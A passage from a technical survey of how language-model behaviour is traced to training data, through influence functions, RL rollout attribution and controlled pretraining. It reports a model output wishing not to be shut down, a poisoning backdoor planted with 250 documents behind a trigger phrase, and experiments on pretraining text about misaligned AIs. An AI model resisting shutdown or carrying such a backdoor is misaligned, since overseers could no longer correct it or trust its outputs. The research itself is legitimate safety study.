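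The first sum is the average replay effect, and the second comes from the change in which rollouts appear. Rege shows that the replay effects for all possible sequences don't determine the total, because replays contain no information about how the probabilities $q_\epsilon$ change.

An analyst can identify the total effect from training logs if the model influences later data only through the probabilities of its own answers, and if the analyst knows those probabilities and the training rule. The analyst can then reweight the logged sequences by how much more or less likely a changed model would have been to write them, and use them in place of sequences from that model. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed reward function should meet the first condition, but a system that chose new prompts by an unknown rule based on the model's progress would not.

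Even when the condition holds, the weights can become unmanageable. If the changed model were 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 later rollouts, the whole sequence would need a weight of about 21,000.

Replays are more trustworthy when the learning rate, $\eta$, is small. Rege shows that the gap between the two effects is then of order $\eta^2$, if no choice has a probability too close to 0 or 1. Language models give most possible answers a probability very close to 0, so it's unclear how far this result applies to them.

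### BehaviorTrace and the responsible rollouts

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used a set of tools called BehaviorTrace to test attribution on a planted behaviour. The behaviour was to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned the association from ten fine-tuning examples, then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per step. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that earned this bonus.

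There is good evidence that such rollouts matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, with bonuses available throughout training, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rewarded rollouts. The share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 15 to 35 percentage points across three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

#### Scoring by step

Nautiyal first recorded one gradient per training step and gave all 16 rollouts in the step the same score. He measured each method by its precision. If 1,500 rollouts earned the bonus, for example, precision is the share of the 1,500 highest-ranked rollouts that earned it. A random ranking would score about 9%. The targeted methods, which compare each gradient with the gradient of producing "QZXBT", scored 38% to 42%, or about 4.1 to 4.9 times chance.

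However, ranking the steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. This control beat every targeted method in two of the three runs. Picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps would have done even better, at five times chance, because all the bonuses came in the first fifth of training.

Gradient size works because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. It samples four answers to each prompt and gives answer $j$, with reward $r_j$, the advantage

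$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model. If one answer earns a bonus of 8 and the others get nothing, the advantages are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. The bonuses therefore create gradients where there would otherwise be none. Large gradients reveal when the model was learning something, whatever it was learning.

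In the first 200 steps, every method and a random ranking scored within about 3 percentage points of chance. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have beaten chance by only about 11 points, because rollouts in the same step shared a score.

#### Scoring individual rollouts

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer and tested whether the methods ranked answers containing "QZXBT" above other answers to the same prompt. The methods seemed to work at first, but so did ranking answers by the probability the model assigned them. By this stage of training the model nearly always produced "QZXBT", so answers without it had a low probability.

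The table gives the AUCs after correcting for this, with 0.5 as chance.

| Training run | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Neither measure worked in all three runs. When Nautiyal sampled new answers from the second model, the AUC for gradient direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A single run could therefore have supported either conclusion.

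This test also doesn't measure attribution directly. The training logs didn't keep the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal used new answers that the model was never trained on. A high AUC would have shown that a method recognises the behaviour, which a text search for "QZXBT" does perfectly, but not that the method finds the rollouts that caused the behaviour.

Two other pitfalls concern how the gradients are built. An early version of the code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 vocabulary entries and none of the trigger words. The second pitfall is the target's context. Gradients for the tokens (pieces of text) that make up "QZXBT" consistently aligned with a target taken from real answers, but not with one that put the word at the start of an artificial reply. In one run, they pointed the opposite way from the artificial target. This suggests scoring short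 spans of text instead of whole rollouts, although a behaviour such as sycophancy may not be confined to a few tokens.

BehaviorTrace provides no evidence that the tested methods can find the responsible rollouts. It covers only one small model, one training algorithm and one nonsense word, so it doesn't rule out that they could in other settings. The problem with gradient size may differ under algorithms that don't divide rewards by their standard deviation.

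### Following a rollout through later updates

Most other attribution methods for reinforcement learning aim to improve training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, score each record by how well its gradient matches a target within one round of data collection and training. They acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, drop rollouts whose gradients point away from examples of good reasoning, and report better results on maths, physics and social reasoning.

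The most promising candidate for a causal estimate comes from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*. Their method follows the small parameter change $\Delta$ that results from removing one training example. In later rounds, each update transforms it according to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{old}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the change at the beginning of the round. The matrix $A$ describes how a change in the parameters alters later gradients on the same data. The matrix $B$ describes how it alters which data the model collects. Setting $B$ to zero gives a replay.

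Liu and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining two simulated robots without random subsets of the data, then letting them collect new data. The linear datamodeling score was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients without following later updates. Including $B$ made almost no difference. But the test covered only two rounds, so changes in data collection had little time to build up. Liu and colleagues warn that these changes could matter more elsewhere.

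They also used the replay version to filter rollouts while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic. Filtering brought toxicity down to a given level more than three times as fast as standard training. This is a good result for data selection, but they didn't test whether the method finds the rollouts behind an unwanted behaviour, and its scores of about 0.2 on the robots are too low to assume that it does.

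A developer can get a clearer causal answer by attributing the behaviour to a reward rule rather than to individual rollouts. In Nautiyal's experiment, this would mean repeating the training without the bonus and letting the model write new rollouts throughout. This comparison has a definite counterfactual but needs many runs. With identical settings, the three original models produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With that much variation, estimating the effect of the bonus with a standard error of 10 points would take 18 runs with it and 18 without.

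## Attributing behaviour to pretraining data

A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand examples, so a developer can retrain on altered versions of it dozens of times. Developers can rarely do this with pretraining, since they train their largest models on trillions of tokens, usually in a single run. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, to train each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so one run of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.5 million H100 hours. Twelve such runs on each of two training sets would take over 130 million hours.

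Scoring the data also takes a lot of compute. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report in *IF-GUIDE* that computing influence scores for one billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one H100. At that speed, scoring 15 trillion tokens would take over two million hours.

Web text is also full of copies, quotations and paraphrases, so the leave-one-out effect of a single page is likely to be near zero even if its content matters a great deal. Later training stages can weaken or even reverse what the model learned in pretraining. Comparing text a finished model was trained on with text it wasn't trained on does not solve these problems, because such zero-run designs are subject to confounding.

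### Influence functions from 2023 onwards

Influence functions had mostly been used on small models when Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The inverse Hessian is far too large to compute for models of this size, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

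The passages about survival instinct that scored highly for a model's output expressing a wish not to be shut down come from this work. Influence was sparse, and in larger models the influential passages had a more abstract connection to the output, including across languages. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

These findings are about influence scores, because retraining a 52-billion-parameter model without the top passages to see what changed would have been too expensive. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the later research that compared influence scores with other evidence. The most influential passages for a fact often don't state it, although this mismatch shrinks in larger models. In a benchmark that covered data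 selection, toxicity filtering and tracing facts, no attribution method did best on all three.

Researchers have also moved towards methods that trace an example's effect through later training updates. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter according to its recent gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and compared the estimates with the actual effect of dropping an example from one update. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B at the lowest learning rate tested. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.28 for Llama.

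In tests on small image classifiers, the errors also grew with the number of updates after the example. Pretraining uses large learning rates and very long runs, so these estimates are probably least accurate for text the model saw early.

### Toxic text that document scores missed

To test influence scores, Coalson and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on one billion tokens of web text and scored every document by its average influence on a set of toxic completions. They then removed the top-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

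Part of the problem was that toxic completions contain ordinary words and punctuation, so documents could score highly for words like "the". Document length also contributed, because a document with thousands of tokens may have one toxic sentence, and a single score mixes that sentence with everything around it. Coalson and colleagues add that the removed documents may have been redundant, since a model could still learn toxicity from the remaining toxic text.

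Their method, IF-Guide, scores each token. Let $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless completions. Up to a constant, the influence of token $j$ in document $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = -\,(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{ij}(\theta),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on that token alone. Subtracting the harmless gradient removes what the two kinds of completion have in common. IF-Guide then looks for documents with many tokens in the top 1%, and marks those tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has marked 2% of the data.

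It doesn't delete the marked tokens. For each document, with $T$ as its set of marked tokens and $p_j$ as the probability that the model gives token $j$, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j \notin T}\log p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T}\log p_j,$$

so training makes the marked tokens less likely. For Pythia-1B, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%. Removing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged brought it down only to 36%. IF-Guide had a cost in fluency, since perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2.

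This is a good result for making a model less toxic, but much weaker evidence about where the toxicity came from. Penalising a token teaches the model to avoid something, as swapping the labels of a preference pair does, so the marked 2% didn't necessarily cause nine tenths of the toxicity. A better test would leave those tokens in the text but drop them from the loss. The comparison with the classifier also changes both the choice of text and what training does with it at the same time. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a classifier for individual tokens that needs little compute might do as well, once one counts the compute used for the influence scores.

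### Tracing a circuit to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces parts of the network that perform a known function, rather than output properties such as toxicity, back to the training data. It mainly studies induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley".

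They used the influence formula, but made the behaviour score measure how well the head does its job and computed the gradients and Hessian over only the head's own parameters. They then repeated the part of pretraining around when the heads form, in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. In some runs they ignored the gradients of the most influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the data, and in others they inserted extra copies of such samples.

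Ignoring the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. This is a well-controlled test, because ignoring a sample's gradient leaves every other sample at its original place in training. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and near-gibberish strings.

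However, most of the altered models eventually reached about the same head scores as the originals. The top 10% of samples had about half of the total positive influence, so adding up the scores would predict a large and lasting loss without them. Induction heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples. These heads seem to form on almost any large body of text, whichever small part of it is left out. The influence scores indicate how fast a head forms, but not whether it forms.

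The same changes to the data also affected in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible confounders. Repetitive text could improve induction heads and in-context learning independently, and changing the data can't rule this out.

### Distance to the final parameters

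Any influence score depends on the behaviour one chooses to explain. Nishida and colleagues avoid the choice by asking how far each example moved the model towards its own final parameters, $\theta^*$. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters before update $t$, $\Delta_t$ the whole update, and $\Delta_{t,k}$ the part that comes from example $k$ in the batch. The example's contribution is

$$2\,\Delta_{t,k}^{\top}(\theta^* - \theta_t) \;-\; \Delta_{t,k}^{\top}\Delta_t .$$

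The first term is large when the example pushes the model towards its final state. The second term includes the product of the example's update with each of the other updates in the batch, so two examples that push in the same direction reduce each other's contributions. This accounts for a little interference, but only between examples in the same batch.

Nishida and colleagues estimated these contributions using saved checkpoints from 18 training runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Literary text was more prominent among the top contributors early in training, and text about science and computing became more so later. Scores for particular kinds of test text didn't consistently show this shift.

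The measure is useful for describing a training run, but it doesn't estimate what would happen without an example. Whatever the data, the contributions of all the batches add up to the squared distance between the initial and final parameters, much as Shapley values add up to the total. Suppose two identical updates each move a single parameter by 0.5, from 0 to its final value of 1. The squared distance to the final value falls from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0, so the first update contributes 0.75 and the second 0.25. Removing either update would also change the final parameter, which the measure treats as fixed.

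### Attributing behaviour to a training stage

Sometimes the question is which stage of training produced a behaviour. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Attribution*, define this with potential outcomes. The treatment is whether a set of updates $S$ took place. If training has $K$ updates and $\phi$ is the behaviour score, the effect of the stage is

$$\tau_S = \phi\big(\theta_K(1_S)\big) - \phi\big(\theta_K(0_S)\big),$$

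where $\theta_K(1_S)$ are the actual final parameters and $\theta_K(0_S)$ are the ones from a run that skips the updates in $S$ and carries out the others on their original data. In reinforcement learning, this would be a replay.

To estimate $\tau_S$ without retraining, Zhang and colleagues take the change that each update made and follow it to the end of training. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_k$ and batch Hessian $H_k$, this gives

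$$\hat\tau_S = \nabla\phi(\theta_K)^{\top}\sum_{t \in S}\Big[(I-\eta_{K-1}H_{K-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\Big](\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

The full version of the method also handles momentum and weight decay, two common additions to gradient descent, but not AdamW. It assumes that the developer kept a complete record of training, that later updates respond linearly to the change, and that the effects of the skipped updates add up.

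Additivity is a poor assumption for a long stage. If a parameter starts at 0 and each update moves it half the remaining distance to 1, it reaches 0.999 after ten updates. Skipping any one of them leaves it at 0.998, a difference of about 0.001, which the formula gives exactly. Summing these differences over the stage gives about 0.01, but skipping all ten updates leaves the parameter at 0, a difference of 0.999. The estimate is about 100 times too small because, when only one update is skipped, the other nine still move the parameter almost as far. A pretraining stage has many thousands of updates, most of which probably overlap in this way.

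Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining. The correlation was about 0.95 for a small classifier of handwritten digits. For a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, it was 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the stage, and for photographs of faces it was 0.55 to 0.84. These correlations are calculated across test examples, so they measure how well the estimates identify which examples a stage affected most, and they would be just as high if every estimate were 100 times too small. Zhang and colleagues list pretraining-scale models as an open question.

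#### Approximate unrolling

A related method, SOURCE, estimates the effect of one example during a particular stage. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into $L$ segments. Segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ updates, an average learning rate $\bar\eta_\ell$, an average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$ and an average gradient $\bar g_\ell$ for the example. With $n$ training examples, the estimated effect of removing the example is

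$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_K)^{\top}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell,$$

$$\bar S_\ell = \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell), \qquad \bar r_\ell = (I-\bar S_\ell)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell.$$

Here $\bar r_\ell$ is the example's contribution during segment $\ell$, and each later $\bar S$ determines how much of it remains. To attribute a behaviour to the first of two stages, one keeps only the term $\bar S_2\bar r_1$ and divides by the size of the first dataset. With a single very long segment, $\bar S$ shrinks to zero and the formula becomes the ordinary influence function.

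Later training mostly erases an example's effect in directions where the later loss curves sharply. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 updates leave less than 0.01% of the effect in a direction with curvature 1, but 90% in a direction with curvature 0.01. If the same holds in large models, behaviour learned in pretraining should survive best where the post-training data hardly constrain it.

SOURCE's derivation assumes that gradients and Hessians have constant averages within a segment and are statistically independent from one update to the next. Like the influence function, SOURCE is a first-order estimate. These approximations let it work from only a few checkpoints, six in the experiments. When Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on one dataset and then on another, SOURCE predicted the effect of removing first-stage images better than standard influence functions did. The largest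 model they tested had 120 million parameters. SOURCE accounts for later stages through $\bar S$, but it scores a group of examples by adding up their individual scores, so it can miss redundancy among duplicates in the same stage.

### Pretraining with and without a chosen group

Controlled pretraining starts with the documents rather than the behaviour. The researcher chooses a group of documents, trains one model with the group and one without it, and measures the difference in behaviour. This doesn't require assuming that the effects of individual documents add up, because the whole group is included or left out together. But each comparison tests only one group, so the researcher has to guess in advance which documents matter.

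Tice and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with text about AI. Their filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, and the synthetic documents about aligned or misaligned AIs made up about 1% of the training tokens. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action over the alternative, on questions with and without matching synthetic documents.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
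|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model that had seen extra documents about aligned AIs.

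The documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned behaviour before post-training, but after post-training, the model that had seen them was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. If so, the sign of these documents' effect depends on what the model trains on later, and an attribution score computed before post-training would have the wrong sign for the final model.

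Each condition had only one training run, and the error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompt, not between runs. The 36-point fall is probably too large to be noise, but the 6-point rise and the reversal after post-training could be noise.

#### Counts and fractions of planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether the number or the fraction of planted documents matters. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more clean data.

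The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Because dataset size grew with model size, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean data. This made little difference, so the number of planted documents was a much better exposure mapping than their share of the training data.

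The result also implies a threshold between 100 and 250 documents at which the attack starts to work. In a model trained on 500 of them, removing any half would probably leave the attack intact, and the leave-one-out effect of each document would be close to zero.

The result with 250 documents may not extend to other behaviours. Tice and colleagues added over 10,000 times as many tokens about misaligned AIs and saw a rise of 6 points. The 250 documents probably had more effect per token because their trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text duplicates or cancels them, as ordinary web text may do for documents about AIs.

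#### Combining scores with controlled data

Attribution scores can suggest which groups of examples to test. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data, using synthetic tasks whose properties they had set. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest attribution scores lowered average AUC on real tasks by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.004, and removing the lowest-scored tasks raised it by 0.003. The scores therefore contained some information about which tasks mattered, although the effects were small.

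### From small models to large ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use. Suppose a researcher retrains a small model without a group $G$ of training examples and measures the change $f_s(N_s) - f_s(N_s \setminus G)$, where $f_s$ is the small model's behaviour score and $N_s$ is its full training set. To apply the result to a large model, the researcher must assume something about how this change relates to $f_l(N_l) - f_l(N_l \setminus G)$, the same quantity for the large model. The weakest useful assumption is that the two changes have the same sign. A stronger one is that both models would rank different groups in the same order, and the strongest is that the changes are equal in size.

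There is decent evidence that models of modestly different sizes rank training data similarly. Coalson and colleagues used one model to choose toxic tokens and then trained another, with models ranging from 160 million to about one billion parameters. The share of prompts that led to toxic completions stayed within 4.5 percentage points of the share when the model used to choose the tokens matched the one being trained. Matlin and colleagues object that these tests reused the same tokens from the same web text, so they don't show whether whatever made those tokens harmful would also be harmful in a new corpus.

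Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract patterns from samples that were influential for the 14-million-parameter model, then generated new, synthetic text from those patterns. This text raised the 160-million-parameter model's induction head score by 9.8%, while text based on that model's own influential samples raised it by 2.6%. Souly and colleagues' near-constant count held over a more than twentyfold range of model sizes, wider than Chen and colleagues' range.

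The evidence that attributions don't transfer between models is strongest for complex behaviour. The smaller model's top passages for the shutdown reply shared only phrases with the reply, while the larger model's shared its themes. Fine-tuning scores also transfer only partly between models. Nishida and colleagues found the same broad pattern at every size, but several transitions came earlier in larger models, so two models may be at different stages of development when they see a document halfway through the data.

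Small models also can't produce some of the behaviours researchers want to explain. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions because their models couldn't do longer tasks with tools. A model that can't plan blackmail will never blackmail anyone, whether or not it was trained on stories about evil AIs, so the experiment would wrongly suggest that the stories have no effect.

#### Shrinking the dataset

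Smaller models are usually trained on smaller datasets, and Souly and colleagues' result implies that this can mislead researchers who use them to study a larger model's behaviour. Suppose 250 documents cause a behaviour in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. To investigate, a researcher trains a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens drawn at random from the same data. The sample would contain only about 12 of the 250 documents, and even 100 were too few in the experiments. The behaviour would disappear, and the researcher might wrongly attribute it to the larger model's size.

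Keeping all 250 documents would avoid this mistake, but it would raise their fraction about twentyfold. If the behaviour depended on the fraction, the small model would then show it more strongly than the large one. The researcher has to know which exposure mapping is right before designing the small experiment, or run it both ways.

Retraining small models can show that a kind of text is able to cause a kind of behaviour under a given training recipe, which is enough to refute a claim that it never does. Predicting the size of the effect in a particular large model requires at least a series of models of increasing size in which the effect changes smoothly.

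A developer can test some claims without training small models. Tice and colleagues trained a fully pretrained model on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AIs. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. A developer could run the same test on a large model from a saved checkpoint, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. This works for claims about adding text, but testing the removal of text requires a checkpoint from before the model was first trained on it. For stories about evil AIs, which are common on the web, that checkpoint would probably have to come from the first few batches.
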